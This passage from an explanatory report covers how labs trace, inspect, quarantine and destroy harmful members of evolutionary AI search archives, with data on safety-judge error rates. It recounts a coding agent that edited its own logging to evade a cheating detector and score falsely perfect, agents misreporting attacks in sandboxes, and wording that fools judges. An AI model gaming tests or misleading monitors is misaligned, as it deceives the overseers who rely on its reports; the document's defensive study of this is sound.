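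The change looks like ordinary tidying, since a comment in the new code describes it as using a "structured format" instead of text markers. The code does not show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector, but the effect on the search is the same either way. The experiment kept the system's usual rule for choosing parents, which favors high scores, so agent 114 was likely to have more influence on later generations than an equally unexplored agent with a legitimate score.

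Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it. Hiding the code helps, but agent 114 still got past a check it could not read, because its own code produced the evidence. In a safer design, the sandbox would record every real tool call, and the scoring program would compare that record with what the model claimed. Forbidding agents to edit their logging code would be worse, because the progress that led to agent 96 began with such edits.

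A perfect score after two changes is also a good reason to read the code. No other agent in the run scored above 1.67, so agent 114 was either a breakthrough or a measurement error. With a complete lineage, a reviewer could find out which by reading only two changes. A lab could make this routine by having a person read the code change whenever a child reaches the maximum score or improves on its parent by far more than usual. The reviewer should also read any change to logging or tests, even if it barely affects the score.

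### Running the search again

Even a complete log does not always let a lab rerun the search and reproduce the harmful member. The drone company could probably do this if it saved the random seed and the exact version of its simulator. It rarely works when a language model writes the mutations, because the model's output is partly random and customers who use it over the internet often cannot control that randomness. The provider may also change or withdraw the model. Roesner and Kohno note, for example, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is already deprecated.

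Sheth and colleagues mention two further obstacles to reproducing a run in an open-ended system. Intermediate states, such as the feedback an agent received from its environment halfway through, are hard to recreate. Small early differences can also build up until the new run has little in common with the old one. A lab should therefore save what the model wrote at every step as well as the run's settings, so that reviewers can reconstruct what happened even if they can't reproduce it.

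A rerun can be informative even if its results differ from the original. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed running an open-ended search for a fixed time, then splitting it into several copies that continue with different random seeds, to see how far the copies diverge and therefore how predictable such searches are. The same experiment could show whether a harmful member arose by chance.

Suppose the drone company restores the search to the point just before D appeared and continues it ten times. If nine runs produce controllers that ignore obstacles, the cause is probably the setup, perhaps a score that counts parcels but not near misses, and deleting D and its descendants would not prevent the next case. If none do, D was more likely bad luck, but a fault that appears in a quarter of all runs would still be absent from all ten about 6 percent of the time. The company could also start copies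 from several earlier and later points to see when the fault became likely.

Rerunning a search to trace a harmful member requires copies of the whole archive saved at regular intervals, since a single record per candidate does not capture the state of the search. The reruns need the same containment as the original run, because they may well produce the same harm. They are quick in a simulator but can take much longer elsewhere. At two weeks per run, ten full repeats of the Darwin Gödel Machine would take 20 weeks if the lab ran them one after another.

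### Keeping dangerous content out of the main log

A log that supports tracing contains every harmful prompt, program or molecule that the search produced, including those that MAP-Elites would have overwritten. Better logging therefore also makes the log more valuable to thieves.

A lab can ease this conflict by splitting each record in two. The metadata, such as the identifier, parents, descriptor, fitness, flags and disposition, goes into a log that everyone working on the search can read. The payload, which is the prompt, code or molecular structure, goes into an encrypted store that only a few people can open. The log also holds a hash of the payload, so a reviewer can confirm that a file from the store is the original. In the drone example, anyone who can read the log could find D's six descendants, but only someone with access to the code could check which had inherited the zero.

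Published work describes similar designs for AI agent logs, but apparently not for evolutionary archives. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts payloads by default and lets users disclose them one event at a time. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a log that can erase encrypted contents while keeping every row, so the hash chain stays intact. A lab could use the same approach to destroy a payload without losing the record that it existed, but would still have to deal with backups and other copies.

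Some fields that look like metadata belong in the restricted store. Raw judge output may quote the harmful answer, and someone who has the parent could use the exact mutation and random seed to recreate the child.

Even a hash can reveal the payload if the payload is short or comes from a known list. An outsider could hash a known nerve agent's structure, written in standard notation, and look for a match in the log. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random value to each payload before hashing it and keeping that value in the restricted store.

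## How can thousands of odd members be inspected?

A complete log lets a lab trace where any member came from, but the lab still has to find out which members are harmful. People are too slow to read everything. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a study of coding agents, three full-time programmers checked an automatic judge's verdicts, averaging one task per hour for at most eight hours a day. At that speed, one person would need about five working years to check 10,000 programs.

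A lab can instead inspect in tiers. A cheap automatic screen looks at every member, a stronger judge looks at those the screen flags, and experts decide the remaining cases. No research group appears to have published such a scheme for a quality-diversity archive, so this is a proposal, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, did something similar. They had to label 37,660 answers that four language models gave to risky requests in Chinese. Three strong models first labeled each answer safe, unsafe or disputed, and the amount of human checking then depended on how far they agreed:

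| Labels from the three models | Who set the provisional label | Share that people checked |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | The three models | 20% |
| Two against one | A fourth model | 40% |
| All different | The fourth model | 80% |

Three safety experts labeled the checked cases independently before comparing their answers, and their decision overrode the models'. People also read one in five of the cases on which all the models agreed, because comparing the models' answers can't reveal a mistake they all make.

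### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an archive has 10,000 members and 1 percent of them are harmful. The screen catches 90 percent of the harmful members and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15 percent, because harmless members outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. In general, if p is the harmful share of the archive, r the share of harmful members that the screen catches and a the share of harmless members that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

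$$\frac{rp}{rp + a(1-p)}$$

If 10 percent of the members were harmful, about 67 percent of the same screen's alarms would be correct. A lab therefore can't assume that the share of correct alarms measured on a red-teaming archive will hold for an engineering archive, where harm is rarer.

At one case per hour, an expert would need 73 working days to review the 585 alarms. Suppose a second judge reviews them first, with the same error rates as the screen but independent mistakes. It passes on 81 harmful members and about 25 harmless ones, which the expert can review in 13 days. But it also clears nine harmful members, so the screen and the second judge together miss 19 of the 100. Experts should therefore also read some of the cases that the second judge cleared.

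It is optimistic to assume that a second judge's errors would be independent of the first's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports 6,642 human labels on responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful, the kind of material a second judge would receive. Four other judges, tested on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, did little better than chance. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a second judge that was right only 55 percent of the time would pass on about 50 harmful members and 223 harmless ones, so 82 percent of the expert's cases would still be false alarms. It would also clear 40 harmful members.

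### The judge that chose the members

The judge that selected the members should not also clear them. If a search rejects every candidate that the judge flags as harmful, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, then any harmful member in the archive is one that the judge missed. Running the same judge over the archive again would therefore find nothing.

Scores cause a similar problem. A judge's score can be written as

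$$s(x) = q(x) + e(x)$$

where q(x) is the quality that the lab wants to measure and e(x) is the judge's error. A search that keeps the highest s(x) in every niche favors members with large positive errors as well as those with high quality. The more candidates compete for a niche, the more chances the search has to find such an error.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version of Rainbow Teaming that ranked prompts by their score from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Llama Guard rated the final archive as more successful than the normal method's archive, but GPT-4, which wasn't used in the selection, rated it as less successful. Many prompts also reached the maximum score early, after which the search had almost no way to rank them against each other.

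The same study applied Rainbow Teaming to requests for help with cyberattacks. The search and the final automatic scoring used the same two-model procedure, which classified every prompt in the archives as successful against all four target models. Human experts put the success rate at 94 and 92 percent for two of the targets and 80 percent for each of the other two.

Repeated sampling can exploit a judge's errors even without evolution. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, 10,000 harmless responses will produce about 100 apparent successes. In one comparison, this attack ranked first by success rate but fell to last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

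Using a judge from another company is sensible, but different judges can make the same mistakes. For some kinds of request, the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Three of the four judges each judged 51 to 59 percent of responses correctly overall, but only 17 to 30 percent of those that the other three judges had all misjudged. An independent check should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as a record of what a program did in the sandbox instead of another model's reading of its code.

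A search may also find wording that misleads judges. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, added harmless-looking text around harmful responses without changing the harmful part. This reversed 57 to 100 percent of the correct alarms from three general-purpose language models used as judges, but only 3 percent of those from a classifier trained for the task. However, an attack optimized using the classifier's internal weights reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts.

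### How often judges are wrong

In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues decided to trust automatic judges about as much as people, based on 100 responses that four team members labeled. Pairs of labelers agreed 83 percent of the time on average. The labelers agreed with GPT-4 in 81 percent of cases and with Llama Guard in 78 percent. Agreement on such a sample may not show which kind of mistake a judge makes, which later studies report more clearly.

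Gao compared judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. Yang and colleagues tested seven published safety judges on answers to reworded or disguised requests. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran 13 models on the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmful. In two 2025 studies, people checked a sample of a judge's verdicts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* used 270 responses, and *SARSteer*, which concerns language models that accept audio, used 500. Some of the rates below are recalculated from the published counts.

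| Judge | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao: trained classifier | 3% | 16% |
| Gao: three general-purpose models | 35–94% | 1–13% |
| Yang and colleagues: seven safety judges | 36–77% | 3–69% |
| Hu: GPT-5.4 mini | 19% | 10% |
| *SARSteer* | 2% | 14% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 13% | 13% |

None of these judges is as good as the screen in the example, which missed 10 percent and wrongly flagged 5 percent. On the same archive, GPT-5.4 mini would catch 81 harmful members and wrongly flag roughly 1,000 harmless ones, so about 8 percent of the members it flagged would be harmful. Gao's general-purpose models were small and their prompts were untuned, so their miss rates are probably a poor guide to how the best current models would do.

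A judge's average accuracy can also hide poor performance on some kinds of answers. In Yang and colleagues' study, all seven judges missed most of the harmful answers in two unusual text formats, which were also the formats that produced harmful answers most often. The best judge caught 14 percent of them in one format and 26 percent in the other. A search that rewards unusual members is likely to reach such formats, so a lab should test its judge separately on different parts of the archive.

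Small samples also leave a lot of doubt. Mitra's estimate of a 12 percent error rate for the refusal-phrase judge came from only 50 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 24 percent. Most of the mistakes were ambiguous answers that the judge counted as refusals, and Mitra found no refusals counted as compliance.

Part of the disagreement is about policy. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe because it repeats the message without a warning. One judge rated the translation safe, as many labs would. A published error rate therefore applies only to labs that share the study's definition of harm. Gao recommends that researchers test a judge on a human-labeled sample of the data they are studying and report both how much harm it misses and how many of its flags are correct.

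Human labels have errors too. Two annotators in Gao's study agreed on 75 of 80 altered responses. In two of the five disagreements, the harmless-looking text had misled a person, as it had the judges. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with people who do this work. It found that most of them trusted human judgment more than automatic judges but had no common standard for choosing annotators. One had hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while others relied on students or colleagues.

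A judge's confidence can help a lab decide which cases people should read first. When Hu set aside each model's least confident verdicts for human review, the error rate on the rest fell for every model, though by different amounts. The general-purpose models were all overconfident, so a lab can use their confidence to rank cases but shouldn't read "95 percent sure" as a 5 percent chance of error.

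### Checking what the screen passed

The ten harmful members that the screen missed are now among 9,415 unflagged ones, and a lab can look for them only by sampling. Suppose a reviewer checks n members at random and finds nothing. If a share p of the collection is harmful, the chance of that result is about

$$(1-p)^n$$

For n = 300 and p = 0.01, this is 4.9 percent. Three hundred clean checks therefore rule out harmful shares well above 1 percent, but a share of about 1 percent remains plausible. The ten missed members make up about 0.1 percent of the unflagged ones, so a reviewer who checked 300 unflagged members would have a 72 percent chance of finding none of them. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every harmful member. A reviewer who recognized only 80 percent would need about 375 checks to learn as much.

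The same formula gives the chance of missing a whole bad region. If harmful members fill one region that holds 1 percent of the archive, 300 random checks will miss it about 5 percent of the time. A lab can do better by dividing the archive into 100 regions of 100 members and checking three in each, which also takes 300 checks. If every member of the bad region is harmful, the reviewer is certain to find it. If half are, the reviewer misses every harmful member 12 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for random checks. If only a tenth are, the two methods do about equally badly.

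Archives suit this well because their descriptors already divide them into niches. In a MAP-Elites grid, a region would have to be a block of neighboring cells. But the descriptors may not match the hazard. If the drone company sorted its controllers by speed and altitude but the fault was ignoring obstacles, the faulty controllers might be scattered across the grid. Inspectors could also use the log to spread the checks by taking some members from every lineage.

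*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) provides some evidence for spreading a sample across groups, though it studied ordinary skills rather than harm. Saban grouped 1,253 difficult test questions by which models failed them, then used a sample of questions to estimate where another model was weakest. With 50 questions spread across the groups, the estimated ranking of weaknesses had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.34 for random questions (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Spreading 50 questions across the original benchmarks instead gave a correlation of 0.64. With 100 questions, the benchmarks gave 0.76 and Saban's groups gave 0.74. This suggests that some sensible spread matters more than finding the perfect grouping.

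### Why agents take longer to inspect

A reviewer can judge a prompt from one or a few responses, but an agent may do harm only after many steps, and its own account of those steps can be misleading. Saban examined 630 runs in which attackers tried to make coding agents leak data from a sandbox. For one family of attacks, a language model judge reported success in 73 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the agent, but the sandbox recorded no network commands because the agents had described the harmful step without carrying it out. For another family, the judge reported no successes against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the sandbox recorded that the agent had executed the attack in 9 of its 30 runs.

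Judges can do better when they see what happened. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a judge of web-browsing agents received the full record of each run and the final state of the website, including orders and shopping carts. It agreed with human reviewers on 88 to 91 percent of verdicts over 1,584 runs. The attacks and agents differed from Saban's, so better evidence may not explain all of the improvement. The reviewers saw the same evidence as the judge, so the comparison couldn't reveal any harm that the evidence left out.

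Even a full record covers only the tasks that someone ran. The refund agent seemed safe until round 60, and SEABench's monitor often missed harm from changed tools. An inspection should therefore cover the agent's saved notes, tools and instructions, and include a long simulation of its use. That is too much work to do for every agent in a large archive. A lab could reserve the long test for agents it plans to use and for those with many descendants, since a fault in one of these parents can spread the furthest.

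### When to inspect again

A member that passed inspection may need to be inspected again even if it has not changed, because judges, target models and knowledge of hazards change. Sheth and colleagues' argument that safety checks go out of date applies most directly to agents that keep learning. The triggers for reinspection below are a proposal.

| What changed | What to inspect again | Must the members run again? |
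|---|---|---|
| The judge or its threshold | All stored outputs | No, if the log holds the raw outputs |
| The target model | Prompts, and agents that will use the new model | Yes |
| Knowledge of a hazard | Members with the relevant feature, and their relatives | Only if the feature is not visible in the code or structure |
| An agent's tools, permissions or memory | That agent | Yes |

The table should include changes of threshold because they can matter as much as a new judge. Qwen3Guard, one of the judges in Yang and colleagues' study, can label an answer "disputed" as well as "safe" or "unsafe." Counting "disputed" as unsafe rather than safe raised the share of harmful answers it caught from 45 to 60 percent, but also raised the share of safe answers it wrongly flagged from 7 to 15 percent.

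Before switching judges, a lab can test the new one on members that experts have already labeled. It can then run the new judge over the whole archive and send experts only the members whose verdict changed, so that they don't have to review hundreds of familiar false alarms again. The experts' labels come mostly from members that the old screen flagged, so the test set also needs some members from the random checks. Otherwise, it will contain few of the cases that the old screen missed, and catching those is the main reason to switch.

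A new target model requires more work, because earlier models' responses don't show how it will respond. Prompts that failed against a well-defended model may succeed against a weaker one, so a lab shouldn't permanently mark them as harmless.

Learning about a new hazard can let a lab search for only the members it affects. If chemists discover that a certain molecular fragment is toxic, a lab can look for the fragment in every stored structure without synthesizing any of the molecules. If someone finds a security flaw in a software library, the lab can list the stored programs that use that library.

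### Strange but harmless

If the lab in the example deleted everything the screen flagged, it would lose 495 harmless members to remove 90 harmful ones. Judges often react to how something looks, so the harmless members lost would not be a random sample. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026), for instance, sometimes flags innocent questions about family gatherings or romantic interest.

*Exstill* (2026), a company's report on its own two guard models, tested them and competing guards on 1,000 harmless prompts that look especially toxic. The company's models flagged 7 and 15 percent of the prompts, while versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 73 and 82 percent and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 91 percent. The company has an interest in this result, but Hu also found a strong bias toward flagging in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 85 percent of harmless content.

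Suppose that 500 of the 9,900 harmless members look dangerous, and that the screen flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the other harmless members. False alarms then rise from 495 to 870, and 400 of them come from the 500 members that look dangerous. In the drone archive, a judge that associated low flight with accidents might flag controllers A and C along with D, although only D is dangerous.

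Losing such members could remove some of the search's stepping stones. A lab can reduce the loss by setting flagged members aside until someone has looked at them, and by asking reviewers to name the harm they expect instead of writing "suspicious." It can also add known harmless oddities to the reviewers' cases to measure how often they reject them. A "disputed" label helps when reviewers can't agree. Yang and colleagues needed it for only 465 of their 37,660 answers, about 1 percent.

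Some apparent false alarms are labeling errors. *GLiGuard* reports in its error analysis that many prompts labeled safe in its benchmark were debatable and reasonable to flag. A lab should reread a sample of a judge's false alarms before retraining it to be more tolerant.

### The people who read the material

Tiered inspection reduces how much harmful material people read in total, but it concentrates that material in the experts' work. In the example with two independent judges, 1 percent of the archive is harmful, but 81 of the 106 cases that reach an expert are. This hardly matters for molecules or drone controllers. It matters more for prompts and responses about violence, self-harm or child abuse, and nobody seems to have measured how reading them affects the people who inspect search archives.

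There are few published safeguards for annotators. Gao's annotators knew in advance what they would read, took part voluntarily and could stop at any time. A formal ethics review may not add much, since *Who Pays the Price?* qualified for an exemption because its annotators were judged to face no more than minimal risk. The exemption was probably reasonable for records of online shopping, but it would be harder to defend for a red-teaming archive.

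A lab could also use the archive's descriptors, which often show a prompt's risk category before anyone opens it, to let a reviewer decline self-harm cases and still work on fraud. Reviewers could see a short summary first and open the full text only if the summary did not settle the case. The lab could also limit daily hours on the worst categories to well below the eight that *SWE-Cycle* allowed for checking code, and rotate that work among several people. A reviewer who stops should not have to explain why or lose pay, because either would make the right to stop hard to use.

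## When should a harmful member be kept, quarantined or destroyed?

Once reviewers have confirmed that a member is harmful, a lab can keep it with a warning, quarantine it, disarm it or destroy it. Disarming means replacing the member with a version that can no longer do the harm but still serves some purpose, such as a program without its destructive part. The lab then has to quarantine or destroy the original.

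| Disposition | Who can open the member | Can it have children? | What happens to its cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Everyone working on the search | Yes | It stays filled |
| Quarantine | A few named people | No | The search treats it as empty unless the lab blocks it |
| Disarm | Everyone, but only the harmless version | Only the harmless version | The harmless version may take it |
| Destroy | Nobody | No | The search treats it as empty unless the lab blocks it |

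No one appears to have published rules for choosing among these options in a search archive, so the decision table below combines practices from other fields.

### What to weigh

A harmful member can be useful as evidence of how the search went wrong, as a test of a new defense, or as a stepping stone. Almost any member might be useful someday, so before keeping one, a lab should ask for a named person with a specific plan for it.

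Let V be the value of keeping the original, q the chance that it leaks while it is still dangerous, H the harm a leak would do, and s the share of that harm that would happen anyway because attackers could find the same thing elsewhere. Keeping the member makes sense if

$$V > q\,H\,(1 - s)$$

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows how they interact. For example, q is larger when the hazard lasts longer. If thieves have a 1 percent chance of copying the archive each year, their chance of getting a prompt while it still works is 1 percent if it stops working after a year, but their chance of getting a molecule that stays toxic for fifty years is almost 40 percent.

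If anyone could find a harmful member in an afternoon, a leak would add little harm, but the lab would also lose little by destroying it, since it could find the member again. The decision is hard when a member is valuable, dangerous and difficult to rediscover.

Legality comes first in the table, rather than being a term in the formula, because research value doesn't make illegal possession legal. A reviewer stops at the first row that fits.

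| Situation | Disposition |
|---|---|
| The law may forbid the lab to hold the member | Stop the search, lock the files and get legal advice before doing anything else |
| A harmless version would serve every planned use | Disarm, then destroy the original |
| A leak could cause deaths or comparable damage, and nobody needs the original | Destroy |
| A leak could cause such damage, but a defender needs the original | Quarantine, with a date for the next review |
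| The member corrupts the scores or records that the search relies on | Quarantine |
| Reviewers disagree about the harm | Quarantine until a set date |
| The possible harm is limited and the search is well contained | Keep, with a warning |

The next table applies these rules to four typical cases. A jailbreak prompt gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and an exploit is a program that uses a security flaw to break into a system.

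| Member | Main considerations | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | Limited harm in most cases, easy to rediscover, useful for testing a fix | Keep in the red team's restricted archive |
| Working exploit | Serious harm until users install a fix, useful to the vendor | Quarantine and report the flaw, then disarm |
| Toxic molecule | Possibly extreme harm, no expiry date, few legitimate uses | Destroy |
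| Agent that cheats its tests | Little direct harm, but a high score that attracts offspring | Quarantine at once |

The prompt can stay a parent because the red team's job is to find attacks and its whole archive is already restricted. A few prompts need quarantine, such as those that get a model to give usable instructions for a weapon.

An exploit can still cause harm after the vendor releases a fix, because many users install updates late or never. The lab should therefore keep it out of the archive even then. A disarmed version that only checks for the flaw would serve most later tests.

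Nobody can disarm a molecule in this way, but a drug company could destroy the structure and keep the archive cell, the predicted toxicity and the date. The company need not destroy the structures of well-known nerve agents, since they are already public and it may need them to test its toxicity filter.

An agent that cheats, such as agent 114 with its false perfect score, may not endanger anyone, but it needs quick action because its score makes it likely to be selected as a parent. Once quarantined, it is a good test case for a repaired evaluator. If the agent still gets a perfect score, the repair has failed.

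### Why a deleted member comes back

Suppose the drone company deletes controller D, which flies fast just above the street, and lets the search continue. At the end of the run described earlier, the grid held seven controllers, so six remain. One of them is D's parent, C. The search picks C one time in six, and suppose that one in 50 of C's children flies fast and low. A replacement for D will then appear about once every 300 evaluations. The chance of at least one in 1,000 evaluations is

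$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{6} \cdot \tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.96$$

Deleting D also makes the cell easier to enter. While D was there, a newcomer had to deliver more than 2 parcels, but now one that delivers none can get in. Keeping D's score as a minimum would be worse, since the search would then accept only fast, low flyers that deliver more parcels than D.

To keep such controllers out, the company needs a rule that applies to future candidates. It has three main options:

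- It can block the cell, which stops every fast, low flyer. That does nothing about J, D's descendant in another cell, which also ignores obstacles.
- It can reject candidates whose hash is on a list. This stops exact copies, such as one that returns from a backup, but a mutation that changes the target speed by a tenth produces a new hash.
- It can reject a feature, here any obstacle distance below 1 meter. This stops both D and J, and it is the best rule when the company knows what causes the harm.

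The timing of the rule matters too. If the company had rejected short obstacle distances from the start, it would have lost D and G, which led to I, its best controller. Now that I is in the grid, the company would lose much less by applying the same rule. A lab that keeps dangerous stepping stones in an isolated search could therefore remove them after they have produced safe descendants, though it can't know which ones would have produced more.

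A rejection list can also reveal the hazard. A list of forbidden molecular fragments is close to a guide for making toxic molecules, and even a list of hashes is risky when outsiders can guess the entries. Adding a different random value to each entry before hashing protects a log but is awkward for a rejection list, because the software would have to hash each new candidate once with every stored value. A better design uses one secret key for the whole list and keeps the key on a separate machine that returns only "reject" or "accept." Someone could still submit thousands of guesses and see which are rejected, so the lab should limit and record queries.

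### Taking a member out of the parent pool

In plain MAP-Elites, moving a member out of the grid is enough to stop it from having children. Other systems need a change to the selection rule. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues gave every archived agent some chance of becoming a parent, to keep every path to improvement open. Quarantining an agent means setting its chance to zero, which closes some of those paths.

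If a search prefers parents with few working children, deleting an agent's harmful children could also cause trouble. If the software leaves them out of the count, the parent looks less explored than it is. The search will pick it more often and may produce the same kind of child again. The count should therefore include deleted children.

A member can also influence others without being a parent, for example as one of AlphaEvolve's inspiration programs or through logs that other lineages read. A quarantined member has to be removed from those sources as well.

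Quarantine makes the search look worse on the usual measures. If the company removes both D and J, coverage falls from seven of nine cells to five, and the QD-score falls from 158 to 133. A team judged on those numbers has a reason to leave harmful members in place, so a lab should report blocked and quarantined cells separately.

### What to do with the descendants

D's six descendants should not automatically be handled like D, because only G, H and J have its fault. J is still in the grid and should be quarantined with D. G and H have lost their cells, but their code is still in the log's restricted store, so they need a quarantine entry too. I, K and L can stay once they pass the obstacle test.

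Pausing the whole search during the tests is safer than suspending all the descendants while the search continues, and it has little downside if the tests run in a simulator. With D and its descendants gone, only A and C would be left as parents. The search would pick C half the time and produce a new fast, low flyer about once every 100 evaluations, three times as often as before.

Tests of agents and neural networks may miss a fault, so the burden of proof should depend on how severe the fault would be. If it could cause deaths, the harmful member's descendants should stay in quarantine until there is good evidence that they are safe. If it could only waste money, they can stay in the archive unless a test finds a problem.

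A lab could also try to breed the fault out. Ecoffet and colleagues cite foxes that breeders tamed in only 30 generations as evidence that people can still shape the products of an open-ended process afterward. They also mention the cane toads released in Australia, which damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Unlike breeders, who can see whether a fox is tame, a lab sees only whether an agent passes its tests, so selecting for passes may produce agents that hide the fault.

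### Disarmed malware

Malware researchers have long shared dangerous programs, and some of their collections disarm the programs first. In 2020, the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, which covers about 20 million Windows files and includes about 10 million malicious programs. The companies changed settings in each malicious file so that it would not run. They acknowledged that a skilled attacker might still learn something from the files, but argued that attackers had easier ways to get malware.

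EMBER, which the security company Endgame released in 2018, contains features extracted from 1.1 million files, such as their size and the system functions they use, but not the programs themselves. Researchers can use these features to train a malware detector but not to run the programs. The collection also lists each file's hash, so someone with access to a malware repository can look up the original.

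A lab with an archive of evolved programs could use either method, but the argument for releasing SOREL-20M would be weaker if applied to that archive. The malware in SOREL-20M was already in circulation, and security companies had seen it. An evolved program may be new, in which case attackers have no easier way to get it and defenders have no protection against it. Releasing features is also less safe here, because a quality-diversity search is good at finding programs with given features. Someone with a similar search could use a detailed feature list as a target.

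### Pathogens and the last smallpox stocks

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. These laboratories must register, keep an inventory of stored material, get approval before transferring it and report any loss or theft immediately. Anyone who needs access must first pass a government security risk assessment. A clinical laboratory that finds such a pathogen in a patient's sample does not have to register if, among other conditions, it transfers or destroys the material within seven days.

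Labs that keep search archives could adopt several of these rules, especially the deadline. A lab that unintentionally produced dangerous members would have a week to destroy them or transfer them to a group equipped to keep them.

An inventory is less useful for files than for vials. A missing vial is evidence of theft, but a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the inventory still matches. A lab therefore also has to record who opened or copied each member. Officials can try to recover a stolen vial, but a lab can't recall a copied file.

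The dispute over destroying the smallpox virus shows how long such a decision can take. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and the remaining known stocks of the virus ended up in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The organization's member states planned to destroy the stocks in 1999 but postponed the decision that year and have done so repeatedly since.

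Those who want to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus argue that an accident could restart a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century. The last known smallpox death, in 1978, was linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Scientists have since sequenced the virus, and the vaccine uses a different, related virus. Those who want to keep the stocks argue that researchers need live virus to test new drugs, vaccines and diagnostics. They add that destroying the official stocks would not remove any secret or forgotten ones. In 2014, workers found old vials of the virus in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had built the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Both sides cite this result because it suggests that smallpox virus could be rebuilt without the stocks, and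 also that destroying them offers less protection.

The argument about forgotten copies applies even more strongly to an archive, because nobody can show that a file has no other copies, whereas inspectors can count vials at two sites and watch someone destroy them. The argument for keeping a harmful member to test defenses is often weaker, because a lab can frequently produce a similar prompt or program when it needs one. Perhaps the most useful lesson is that a plan to keep something until research is complete can last for decades, so every quarantine entry should have an expiry date and a named person who has to justify an extension.

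### Destroying every copy

Deleting a member from the grid usually leaves many copies elsewhere.

| Place | What may remain | What the lab has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, islands and lists of top members | The member and near-copies | Search by hash, feature and lineage |
| Logs | The code, quoted outputs and the mutation that produced the member | Erase these and keep the identifier and the decision |
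| Caches and outside model providers | Prompts and answers from earlier calls | Empty the caches and ask the provider to delete its copies |
| Backups and checkpoints | The whole archive from an earlier date | Erase them, or repeat the deletion after every restore |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent the member's content | Delete them with the member |
| Trained models | Whatever a judge or program writer learned from the member | Retrain without the member, or guard the model too |

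Searches compare embeddings to measure how similar two members are. These embeddings are easy to overlook because they look like meaningless numbers. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University recovered 92 percent of short texts exactly from their embeddings, so an embedding of a harmful prompt may be almost as sensitive as the prompt.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard US reference for sanitizing the storage devices themselves. Its second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It defines sanitization as making data infeasible to recover for a given level of effort, and it distinguishes three levels. "Clear" protects against ordinary recovery software, "purge" protects against laboratory methods, and "destroy" also makes the device unusable.

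According to NIST, the main change in its revised guidance is a shift from hands-on decisions about individual devices to a program for the whole organization. The revision also discusses how far to trust a vendor's implementation of the clear and purge methods, which matters for labs that use cloud storage because they can't inspect the provider's disks. But the guidance covers storage media, so it doesn't help a lab find cached copies or remove what a trained model has learned.

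NIST's guidance also covers cryptographic erasure, in which the owner destroys the key to encrypted data instead of the data. This suits archives well if the lab encrypts each member with its own key from the start. Destroying one key then makes that member unreadable in every encrypted backup without affecting the others. It does not help if an unencrypted copy of the member or a forgotten copy of the key survives. A thief who already has the encrypted file can also read it later if the encryption is broken, which is a bigger concern for a molecule than for a prompt.

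Destruction also needs a safeguard against haste, because it removes evidence that someone may need later. A provision in the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, not yet in force in late August, is a useful model. It lets courts order offenders to delete intimate images, and it counts data as deleted only if it is irrecoverable. But the order can't require an irreversible step until the time for an appeal has passed. A lab could similarly lock a member immediately, wait two weeks for objections and require two people to approve its destruction. The delay would not be appropriate where the law requires faster action.

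A lab that destroys every copy may still be able to run the search again. The drone company would soon get another controller like D, even without the recorded mutation and random seed, because 300 evaluations might take minutes in a simulator.

Destroying a harmful member mainly protects against people who don't have the search that found it. They can't get the finished, tested member and would have to pay for the computing to find another. If the search is cheap to run and easy to obtain, destruction gives little protection. In the Urbina case, restricting access to the program and its reversed score matters at least as much as deleting the list of molecules. When a lab destroys a member, it should record roughly how many evaluations it would take to find a similar one, so that nobody assumes the deletion ended the risk.

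### Material that a lab may not store

Some material is a crime even to possess. The main example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the risk is greatest when red teaming targets models that generate images. A search that stores the most harmful output in every cell could produce and keep illegal images before anyone has looked at them.

The law differs between countries. Germany punishes people for generating, possessing or distributing CSAM, as *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) explains. In the United States, the Constitution protects some AI-generated material as speech but not all of it, according to Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024). She puts faked pornographic images of teenage girls in the unprotected group. An automatic search can't reliably distinguish protected images from unprotected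 ones.

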